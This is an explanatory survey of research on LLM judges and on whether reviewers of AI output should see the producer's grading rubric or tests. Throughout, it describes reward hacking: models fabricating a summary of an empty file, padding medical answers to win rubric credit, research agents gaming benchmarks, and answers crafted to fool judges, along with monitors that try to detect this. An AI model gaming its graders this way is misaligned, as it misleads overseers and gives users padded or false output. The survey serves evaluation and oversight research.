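# Should reviewers of AI output know the grading rules the producer was held to?

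## Producers, reviewers, grading rules and gaming

Developers of AI systems often have one model check the work of another. In a simple pipeline, a user asks a model, called the producer, for something such as an answer to a medical question, a program or a market report, and may add requirements about length, sources or format. A grader then scores the output by fixed grading rules. These are usually tests the program has to pass when the output is software, and more often a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, when the work is open-ended. Finally, a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, judges whether the output is fit to use. Researchers call a large language model that grades or reviews output an LLM judge.

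The pipeline's designer has to decide whether the reviewer sees the grading rules. A rule-aware reviewer has the rules and can go through them one at a time. A rule-blind reviewer may know what the user asked for but not how the grader scored the result.

The choice matters because grading rules only approximate what the user or developer cares about, so a producer can score well without doing what they wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, or gaming for short. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming when it scores highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. This definition does not require an intent to cheat. In one of the paper's tests, a model must complete a set of tasks that includes summarising an article, but the article's file is empty.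 The model has information that the automatic check looks only for an answer to every task in roughly the right format, and some models make up a summary. In another test, a customer service agent can raise its ratings by offering the rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones.

### A pipeline in use

Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, describe a commercial pipeline that the AI company Anthropic offers to developers. In their example, the request was for a short brief on the economics of public fast charging for electric cars, covering seven topics, including the finances of a named charging company. The producer read the request, while the grader, a fresh copy of the same model, read a rubric that turned each topic into something it could check. For the named company, the brief had to give the net income or loss and cite the annual or quarterly report filed with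 the US securities regulator. The grader sent back the first draft, which cited a news article, and the second, which cited a press release that the company had filed with the regulator. The third passed. All three drafts would have met the request as worded on this point.

Anthropic's product documentation, *Define outcomes*, describes a loop that stops as soon as the grader finds the rubric satisfied. The next person to open the brief is then the reviewer, and may never have seen the rubric. If nobody else looks, the only reviewer is the grader, which is given the rubric by design.

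The example also shows that the request and the grading rules are different documents, so a reviewer can know the request without knowing the rules. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts criteria by where they come from. Some restate the task, some come from mistakes that models have made before, and some come from outside standards such as legal or financial guidelines. A rubric may also cover things that users expect but never say, and sometimes things they do not want at all. For example, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes model-written rubrics that awarded credit for ticket information, event links and Spotify addresses when the user had requested none of them.

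### What the reviewer sees

The grading rules are one of several things that a designer can show to a reviewer or hold back:

- the request, with any requirements the user stated
- the grading rules
- a reference answer, meaning a solution known to be correct
- the production history, meaning the conversation, reasoning and drafts from which the output came
- the identity of the producer
- the verdicts of other reviewers, including the grader's score

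Each of these can vary while the others stay fixed, and experimenters have varied several of them this way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked it. This self-preference was almost the same, at 1.26 positions, when the experimenters removed the five scoring criteria for a sample of the questions. When they kept the criteria but attached the producers' names for another sample, it fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15.

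Removing the criteria changed little else in that study. With and without them, the judges agreed 91.5% of the time on which of two answers was better. This is only weak evidence that grading rules make no difference to reviewers, because the producers had not been working to the criteria, and the criteria were broad headings, such as accuracy and completeness, that a competent judge would probably consider unprompted.

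Identity can still matter, despite the small effect of names. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models sets of story constraints chosen from a common pool, so there was no writing style to recognise. Judges scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had chosen it. Names may have added little in the medical study because the prose already revealed much of the same information.

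Seeing a reference answer can change a judge's performance a great deal. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) asked judges to rate answers already known to be right or wrong. Judges gave known-correct answers one of the top two ratings 73.3% of the time without seeing the correct answer and 97.5% of the time with it. The test somewhat overstates the benefit of a reference, because the correct answers being rated were the benchmark's own. The study also varied whether judges saw part of the production history. An agent revised its answer after reading other agents' remarks, and judges rated the revised answer with and without seeing those remarks. Ratings of identical answers changed, but not in a consistent direction. On one benchmark, one judge rated answers higher when the other agents had all been right and lower when they had all been wrong, while four judges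 did the reverse. Guerra and colleagues conclude that evaluations should report what each judge saw.

Two graders with equally detailed rules can differ in how much of the production history they can see. The grader that Nowicki and Bhat describe cannot see the writer's reasoning. The grader in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) can search a recording of everything the producer did, but is instructed never to award a criterion merely because the producer claimed success. The word "blind" is therefore ambiguous on its own. The "blind" judges in the medical study had the scoring criteria and lacked only the names, whereas a rule-blind reviewer lacks the grading rules but may have any other information.

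Whether the producer knows the rules is a separate decision. In a March 2026 post on building applications with several agents, Anthropic describes giving the generator and the evaluator the same four criteria for web design: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, showing the producer only the user's message and the rubric only to the grader. But the producer was trained on the grader's scores, so it still drifted towards whatever the rubric rewarded. A producer can therefore game rules it has never seen. The rules are also hard to hide from the producer, because any feedback reveals some of them.

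### The score, and an invented answer

Mahmoud and colleagues set out the score as follows. Each criterion k has a weight w, which is positive if the criterion describes something desirable and negative if it describes something to avoid. The grader records g = 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and g = 0 if it is not. The score adds up the credit for desired criteria met and undesired ones avoided, and divides by the total weight:

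score = ( Σ wₖgₖ over desired criteria + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over undesired criteria ) ÷ Σ |wₖ| over all criteria

The result lies between 0 and 1. In a hypothetical example, a user who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The producer's answer does well on all five of the rubric's criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | True of the answer? | Credit |
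|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Warns that the two drugs together can harm the kidneys | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Names an alternative painkiller | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Recommends more than the dose on the label | −5 | No | 5 |

The answer earns 30 out of a total weight of 30, so its score is 1. But it also says, "Taking the two tablets four hours apart removes the risk." This is false, because the danger comes from what the drugs do to the kidneys and blood vessels over many hours. A user who believes it will disregard the two warnings that earned the answer more than half its marks.

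No criterion mentions the timing of doses, and graders often have instructions not to deduct marks for errors outside the criteria, so even a conscientious grader will not mark the sentence down. The grading prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, instructs the model to judge one criterion at a time, add no quality requirements of its own, and ignore failures unrelated to that criterion. Such instructions keep scores consistent, but they also ensure that an unlisted error passes.

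Some rubrics include a general criterion against false statements, but it tends to carry little weight. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria that required the grader to check whether the content was true carried 3.6% of the weight. If the invented rubric included a criterion with that weight and the answer failed it, the score would still be about 0.96.

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses a variant of this formula. It subtracts a penalty when an answer meets an undesired criterion and divides by the positive weights alone. The ibuprofen answer scores 1 under both formulas, despite its false sentence. An empty reply would score 5/30, or 0.17, under the first formula because it recommends no overdose, but 0 under HealthBench's. The difference can be large in practice. When Mahmoud and colleagues scored their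 untrained model on HealthBench both ways, it got 0.474 under the first formula and 0.212 under HealthBench's.

### Two kinds of gaming

In the ibuprofen case the grader made no mistake. It applied five criteria correctly, and the rules were incomplete.

Suppose instead that the answer had no kidney warning, only a statement that the two drugs "can interact". A careless grader might read the warning into that phrase and credit the second criterion. The score would again be 1, although applying the same rules correctly gives 22/30, about 0.73. This time the rules covered the point, but the grader misapplied them. Mahmoud and colleagues, who separated the two kinds of gaming by experiment, found that graders repeatedly made this sort of error by crediting a two-part criterion when the answer supplied one part, treating an implied claim as stated, or accepting a passage on the right topic in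 place of the specific claim.

A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Call the score that a faultless grader would give under the existing rules the correct score. Then

score − true quality = (score − correct score) + (correct score − true quality)

The first bracket is grader error, and the second is the gap in the rules. For the answer with the false sentence, the first bracket is zero, so the second accounts for the whole discrepancy. For the answer without the kidney warning, the first bracket is 0.27. The second bracket is harder to measure because nobody can observe true quality directly.

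Much research on gaming concerns the first bracket. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and define gaming as training that increases the bias while quality stalls or falls. They deliberately created a bias by adding a bonus to the score whenever an output showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A small model trained on health questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. However, they estimated quality using an LLM judge's score under the same rubric without the bonus. A producer that exploited a flaw in the rubric would have raised that score too, and the experiment would have recorded an improvement.

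Knowing the rules could help a reviewer with one kind of gaming and hinder it with the other. A reviewer has to know there was a criterion about kidneys to see that the grader wrongly credited the kidney warning. If it knows the criterion and reads more carefully than the grader did, it can see that the text doesn't meet it. A reviewer that doesn't know the rules but knows enough medicine might still object to the omission. But it would have no reason to look for a less predictable item, like the particular financial filing in the charging brief.

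Checking the five criteria again will not catch the false sentence about timing. The score is still 1, and a reviewer who treats the list as the measure of the answer will approve it. A reviewer who doesn't know the rules must ask whether the advice is right, but still needs some standard to judge by. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the judges who worked without the rubric to rate five general qualities, including completeness and safety, to count specific false claims, and to rank a short accurate answer above a long one with several errors.

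A serious objection to withholding the rules on these grounds is that a rule-aware reviewer has all the information that a rule-blind one would use to spot the false sentence, and the rules as well. If it does worse, either the rules must be distracting it or its instructions must be limiting it to checking compliance, and a designer might fix either problem by asking it to look for other problems too. The reviewer could even look for gaps in the rubric, notice that nothing in it penalises false reassurance, and check the answer for that.

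## How a reviewer who has the rules inherits their gaps

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI provide most of the evidence on whether reviewers who know the rules notice what the rules miss. They trained a small model against rubrics, then had three much stronger models compare its answers with the ones it gave before training. The judges usually chose the trained model's answers when they had the rubric, but usually chose the earlier answers when they didn't.

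### The same rubric, read more carefully

The producer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one copy on 12,519 medical questions and another on 19,806 science questions, and kept about a tenth of each set for testing. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, whose makers generated the criteria automatically from reference answers. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers and a grader scored them against the rubric. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-scoring ones.

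The two training runs in each field, medicine and science, differed only in the grader. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields. The panel's scores were not used in training. Its members had the same rubrics and grading instructions as the graders, so any difference in score had to come from how they read the answers.

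Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took 300 test questions and listed the criteria that the grader credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose an answer to the ibuprofen question newly earns credit for the kidney warning (weight 8) and for naming another painkiller (weight 5). If the whole panel finds no kidney warning in the answer, the rate for that answer is 8/13, or 62%. Counting only new credits shows what the model is learning from training at that moment and leaves out what it could already do.

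Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit went to things no panel member could find in the answers. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger producer models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when trained on the medical questions under the weak grader.

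The results were similar on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics were not used in training. The medical model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The study collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria across the four runs. They fell almost evenly into the three errors described earlier: accepting part of a compound criterion (36%), treating an implied claim as stated (35%) and accepting a passage that was only on the right topic (29%). The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. However, GPT-5.4, itself a panel member, wrote the diagnoses behind these categories.

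A designer can test a grader for these errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes taking an answer, removing the evidence that a criterion requires, and checking whether the grader still awards the credit.

### With the rubric and without it

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the base model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained under the strong grader, where grader error was smallest. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, while judges without it preferred the base model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, both sets of judges reached a majority verdict on 432 questions. On 304 of these, or 70%, the judges with the rubric chose the trained model and the judges without it chose the base model. The opposite split occurred on eight.

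The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table's last column shows how these ratings changed when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
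| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The overall rating fell less under the strong grader than under the weak one. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26, and in science by 0.31 rather than 1.65. But even in the strong-grader science run, the best of the four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

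### Why careful grading leaves the gap open

These rubrics mostly reward content that should be in the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or other undesirable content carried 8.6%. Almost half of the total weight was on particular statements, for example that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The imbalance makes sense because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs but not everything false, irrelevant or overconfident that an answer might include.

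When a producer adds a paragraph, the new text may meet a criterion that requires the answer to include something it had lacked. It will rarely make the answer fail a criterion of this kind that it already met, because the earlier text is still there. A false statement in the paragraph lowers the score only if a criterion covers it, and usually none does. So an extra paragraph with some chance of meeting a criterion raises the score on average, whether or not the rest of it is true or useful, and training reinforces the habit of adding text.

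A more accurate grader gives no credit to paragraphs that only seem to meet a criterion, so the producer has to state the required facts. This probably explains why the strong grader did less harm. But greater accuracy doesn't add a penalty for a false sentence next to those facts.

A reviewer who scores the finished answer by the same rubric repeats the same calculation. Suppose a shorter answer to the ibuprofen question is entirely true but names no other painkiller and doesn't mention a doctor or pharmacist. It earns 21 of the 30 points, or 0.7, while the answer with the false sentence about timing earns all 30. Even an expert reviewer who rechecks the criteria will always rank the partly false answer higher.

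The trained model changed as this reasoning predicts. The share of presence criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a health professional, which a model can attach to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

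Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01). The trained model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

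These are correlations from a single training run per configuration. The researchers suggest shifting weight towards avoidance criteria as a next step, but they did not test whether doing so would have prevented the decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also look for the remedy in the rules. In *Chasing the Tail*, they trace the problem to rewards that cannot separate excellent answers from great ones.

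Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning signal that needs no panel, but it depends on the rubric too. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those answers were under the same model with the rubric hidden:

gap = average log-probability per token with the rubric hidden − the same average with the rubric shown

The gap is normally negative, and it closes as the model learns to write, unprompted, as it would if it had read the rubric. Its correlation with the panel's rubric score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it showed roughly when training under the weak grader had stopped helping. In the strong-grader medical run, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which counts as steady progress by this measure. But the judges who didn't have the rubric rated the answers from that final stage a full point below the base model's.

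### The standards of the rubric-free judges

The rubric-free judges still had rules. They saw the user's question, and their prompt defined the five qualities and described what various scores on each should mean. Much of that prompt worked against long answers, since conciseness was one of the five qualities and padding also lowered an answer's relevance score.

The scale for factual correctness counted errors but not correct claims. An answer with one or two minor errors would get a 5, and one with three or four errors would get a 3. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error and scores 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three errors and scores 3. A patient may well be worse off with three false claims than with one, but the longer answer also contains three times as many true claims.

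The published averages give some idea of how much this matters. The unweighted average of the five changes in the table is −0.79, fairly close to the judges' own overall figure of −1.02. Without conciseness it is −0.26, and without relevance as well it is +0.02. A judge who valued only completeness, correctness and safety, and valued them equally, would have had almost no preference on average. One who gave correctness twice the weight of the other two, as many people would for medical advice, would have preferred the base model.

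The prompt left that weighting to the judges. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when criteria conflict and there is no rule for trading them off. In its example, one answer to a question about getting to a campus gives two options and mentions cost, while another briefly recommends one. Either can win, depending on how the judge weighs information against brevity. The paper uses the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner without stating the weighting that the choice required. Given such conflicts without a trade-off rule, GPT-6.1-sol left its premise unstated in 29.8% of 400 cases. The overall ratings in the medical experiment required the same sort of choice, so they partly reflect weights that nobody wrote down.

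A built-in preference for short answers among LLM judges probably does not explain the result. When Ansari and colleagues had models rank eight answers to physicians' questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. The longer answers may have been better, so this does not prove a bias towards length, but a general dislike of long answers would have produced the opposite pattern. If the rubric-free judges did dislike long answers, the cause was more likely their prompt or the poor quality of the long answers they were given.

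Some penalty for length is also reasonable. *MDIA* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, another medical benchmark, deducts points for long answers on the assumption that shorter ones are often better. But the system the paper describes did worst with answers under 2,000 characters, which left out content the rubrics required.

*MeditronFO* (2026) applies a similar adjustment, taken from OpenAI's evaluation code, to HealthBench scores. It subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters in a response beyond the first 2,000. This adjustment would cut the trained model's gain on HealthBench from 9.6 points to about 5.6, based on the average scores and lengths that Mahmoud and colleagues report.

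On the 718 HealthBench questions where both sets of judges reached a majority verdict, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model 68% of the time, while those without it preferred the base model 57% of the time. The judges without the rubric either penalized length more heavily than OpenAI's adjustment does or objected to errors that the physicians' criteria missed.

The two sets of judges agreed much more often on HealthBench than on the original questions, in 58.5% of cases instead of 27.8%. This fits the explanation based on missing penalties, since HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to things to avoid. But the trained model's answers also lengthened less on HealthBench, to an average of 3,444 characters, which may account for part of the difference.

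### Whether people would agree

Human experts did not confirm the rubric-free verdicts. Medical and science experts supplied about 3,200 labels in each field, but these recorded only whether an answer met a given criterion, and they covered answers from older GPT-4 models and used different rubrics. The panel members' agreement with the experts scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight.

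The strong training grader scored 80, so by this test the panel was no better at reading criteria than the grader it was checking. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-grader runs may have been correct. Nobody has reported asking physicians which of the two models' answers they would rather a patient read.

Agreement among three judges is only limited reassurance. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of criteria scored on a scale. Noise in the labels could explain this, but so could mistakes the judges share. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

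The closest evidence from human reviewers comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers used expert-written rubrics, the better version scored higher in 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half. When they compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 66.9% of the time. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics often did not distinguish between versions of different quality.

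This supports the idea that expert rubrics can miss quality that experts notice. However, comparing two documents may be easier than scoring one, and the rubrics may not have suited these differences in quality. Length mattered here too, but in the opposite direction, since about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better version was associated with its greater length. How a reviewer without a rubric judges a long answer seems to depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

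### What a second judge can reveal

A second judge exposes a flaw in the first only if it doesn't share that flaw. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a chosen feature to the training score, and six of their eight training runs ended in gaming. A judge without the bonus revealed this because its score levelled off or fell while the training score kept climbing. But that judge used the same rubric, so it inherited any gaps in it. The same limit applies to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses a stronger judge to count the criteria that the training judge wrongly credited.

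Judges without the rubric can miss gaming as well. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers. One model, trained to follow instructions with a bonus for self-praise, fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following. Its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded some of the habits the model had picked up. The benchmark also uses different questions, so the decline in instruction following may not have fully carried over.

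*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against simply removing the rubric. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers that tend to mislead judges, many because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Seven LLM judges matched the human preference on 39% to 57% of pairs with no rubric, 47% to 60% with model-written rubrics, and 73% to 85% with rubrics written by human experts. The judges without a rubric had to give a verdict immediately, with nothing like the medical judges' five qualities and error counts. The human rubrics also had an advantage over the medical ones, because no producer had trained against them.

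In the same study, a judge inherited a gap from a model-written rubric. A user had asked for a Java program that would convert any database query from one language to another, which is not realistic. The rubric listed technical features the program should have but didn't cover whether the task was possible. A judge using it accepted a partial converter presented as complete and rejected an answer that stated its limits and offered a workable subset. The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge the problem and led to the opposite choice.

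The objection remains that a rule-aware reviewer could look for other problems if asked. The grading prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues published for the panel requires a yes or no and an explanation for each criterion, and a formula turns those answers into a score. A judge who noticed a dangerous sentence that no criterion covered could not have lowered the score for it. The judges in the rubric-free comparison also had a different task, because they could weigh the whole answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who fill in the producer's rubric than about reviewers who have only read it.

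Judges with more freedom don't reliably use it well. In the RubricBench study, judges who had a human-written rubric but had to choose between two answers sometimes brought in their own considerations, for instance when both answers met every item. In another case, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the judge chose the one that met four of the five items. Pan and colleagues found a similar habit in six smaller models that were given exact criterion results and told not to decide by majority. Whenever a model made the same choice on a conflicting pair in both orders of presentation, it picked the answer that won on more criteria.

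A direct test would have judges assess answers from a producer that had trained against the rubric. The judges would get the five-quality prompt twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

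## What a reviewer without the rules cannot detect

A reviewer who doesn't have the grading rules isn't limited by their gaps, but often can't tell that a required item is missing. Suppose another answer to the ibuprofen question is accurate and clear but names no alternative painkiller. That answer would lose five points out of 30 under the rubric given earlier, but none under a rubric that left alternatives to the pharmacist.

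### One output, two sets of requirements

In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) make this argument about AI agents that run computational studies. They propose that a person approve a "study contract" before the agent starts. The contract fixes the research question, the data, the methods to compare, the metrics, the expected runs and the evidence each claim needs.

Suppose a finished study lacks an item, such as the results file for one metric. One contract requires the item and another makes it optional, so the study is unacceptable under the first and acceptable under the second. A reviewer who sees only the study has the same information under both contracts. A reviewer who follows a fixed rule will therefore reach the same verdict under both, and one whose verdicts vary at random will have the same probability of accepting the study under either.

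Some arithmetic shows what this costs. Let p be the probability that the reviewer rejects the study, and assume for now that it must either accept or reject. If the contract requires X, the reviewer wrongly accepts with probability 1 − p. If X is optional, it wrongly rejects with probability p. So

chance of wrongly accepting + chance of wrongly rejecting = (1 − p) + p = 1

A stricter reviewer makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. A more capable reviewer does no better, because nothing in the study distinguishes the two cases. Abstaining avoids both errors but leaves the decision to someone else.

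Experience can still help on average. If nine out of ten studies that lack X were supposed to include it, a reviewer who always rejects them will be wrong only one time in ten. A reviewer with medical knowledge could notice the missing kidney warning this way, but one with only general experience would be unlikely to notice the wrong source in the charging brief. Reading the request also helps when it includes the requirement.

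Waks and Glocker also describe a contract that calls for 24 runs, of which 20 succeed. A report on those 20 may be consistent, and only someone who knows the plan can ask about the other four. Clinical trials have a similar problem when researchers change the outcomes they report without saying so.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of rubrics that models write for legal work, notes that knowing the rules does not help a reviewer detect violations of requirements the rules leave out.

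### Eight faulty studies

Waks and Glocker tested the idea on eight small study packages. They made a clean and a faulty version of each, and gave every version separately to 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did not see the approved contract. They could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain.

| Fault | Models that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Software or specification differs from the approved version | 18 |
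| Compared methods had unequal budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim extends beyond the evidence | 17 |
| List of files needed to reconstruct the study is incomplete | 17 |
| The work carried out differs from the approved work | 16 |
| A file doesn't match its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
| A required metric file is missing | 1 |

The first six faults left contradictions in the package that a careful reader could find, but the only sign of the last two was that something was missing. Claude Fable 5 flagged seven of the eight faulty packages and no clean ones, so it must have caught at least one of those two. Most models caught neither.

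The models' instructions probably contributed to this. The prompt listed undeclared data splits and missing metric files among the defects to look for, but it also included the statement that "absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect" and an instruction to abstain if the package didn't contain enough information. The models seem to have followed this guidance, since none of them called a faulty package clean. Of the 40 faulty cases they didn't flag, 32 were abstentions and eight were technical failures.

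The two packages with missing items accounted for 33 of those 40 cases. The models gave no verdict on these packages 92% of the time, compared with 48% for clean packages. This comparison is rough because the clean-package figure covers all eight studies. The models may often have noticed that something was missing but been unable to tell whether it mattered.

A simple program that checked the packages against their contracts caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Waks and Glocker warn against treating this as a fair comparison with the models. The program had the approved contract, which the models lacked, and its task was easier because it applied a rule written for the particular fault in each package. They propose a test that gives the program and the models the same information, but have not yet run it.

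The test is also small. Its 144 verdicts came from 18 models judging the same eight faults, so they are not independent results. Waks and Glocker wrote the packages themselves, and some packages still contained details of what had been approved, including the digital fingerprints that helped expose the fault all 18 models found. A study contract covers both what the agent is asked to do and how a checker will judge it, so a reviewer who knew the request but not the grading rules might have recognised the missing items as required.

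### Guessing at the requirements

The models in that test could abstain, but Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, required a yes or no. They took more than 700 programming tasks from three standard collections and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models received the task description and one of the programs, then judged whether the program met the description. The models did not receive the tests, so they had the request but not the grading rules.

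The reviewers often rejected correct programs. When GPT-4o had only to answer yes or no, it rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in the HumanEval collection and 35.9% in MBPP. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault, those figures rose to 73.2% and 87.9%. On MBPP, it then accepted almost no buggy programs, down from 19, but rejected 451 correct ones, up from 184. As before, one kind of error fell as the other rose, although here a better reviewer could in principle have reduced both.

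The effect of the longer prompt varied. On MBPP, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's wrong rejections only from 34.7% to 39.6%. All five models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given in 4,190 wrong rejections. In 14.1% of them, the reviewer had added a requirement that wasn't in the description. In 48.2%, it claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that could prove it. Most of the mistakes were about the code rather than the task's requirements. Some rejections may have been based on reasonable readings of an ambiguous description, since the tests determined which programs counted as correct, not the description.

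Access to the tests could have helped with both kinds of mistake, but the experiment cannot show how much, because no reviewer had them. Jin and Chen do propose a filter that checks the reviewer's fix afterwards by running both the original program and the revised one against the benchmark's tests and some additional ones.

### Recognising gaming

A reviewer who knows the rules can also recognize when an odd choice was a way to raise the score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) collects examples from agents doing machine learning research. One agent forced its predictions to match the known mix of categories in the test data. Another returned meaningless filler during a speed test, which raised its measured output from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. A third reported the best saved version of a model when the task required the final one, which is a fault only because of that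 rule, since reporting the best version would be normal in many projects.

Other kinds of gaming, such as inventing a results file, are suspicious under almost any rules. Knowing the rules helps most when the producer's action would be legitimate under a different measure.

Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether models can find such actions. It contains records of 169 research runs, all of which involve gaming. In 41, the agent gamed the task by itself. In the other 128, a model inserted the gaming commands afterwards and adjusted the later results to match. The typical record has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which involves gaming. The monitor, a model that reviews the record, has to identify the gaming commands.

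The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of gaming commands found with the share of flags that were correct. Muse Wonder scored 61.5, and the other six models scored below 53. Li and colleagues argue that monitors need to understand the task as well as be able to read long records, because deciding whether a command games the grader is a scientific judgment.

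HackBench does not show how much the scoring program helps a monitor. The task description and scoring program are optional inputs, but the main results give one score per model and do not compare monitors with and without these inputs. Even without the scoring program, a monitor might still learn some of the rules, because the records include the task instructions and the contents of any evaluation code the agent opened.

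A reviewer who has the rules can also do something other than fill them in again. In Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, an attacking model reads a criterion and writes an answer designed to score well while violating its purpose. A judge scores the answer on the criterion from 0 to 10. Another model, the verifier, decides whether the answer is genuine or exploits the criterion. The verifier knows the criterion, but not how the attack worked or what score the judge gave. The result is the verified fool rate:

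verified fool rate = answers that score highly and that the verifier calls exploits ÷ all attempted attacks

One of their examples is a rubric that asks only for a helpful, factual and clear answer. A judge might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days to return a purchase when the shop's policy allows only 30 days for electronics. The verifier has to decide whether such an answer does what the criterion was meant to reward.

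Before the researchers rewrote the criteria, 46.4% of the attacks fooled a judge who knew the criterion but not a verifier who also knew it. The rate fell to 36.0% after the rewrite, which added things like limits on the maximum score and statements of what not to reward. This supports the objection that a reviewer who knows the rules can still notice output that exploits them, provided that its task is to look for exploitation. But it doesn't show whether a verifier without the criterion would have done better or worse.

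Accepting the exploitation rate also requires trusting the verifier. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) applied three checking setups to the same attacks and judge scores and measured exploitation rates from 33.3% to 75.6%. Roy and colleagues may therefore have better evidence that their rewriting helped than of how common exploitation was.

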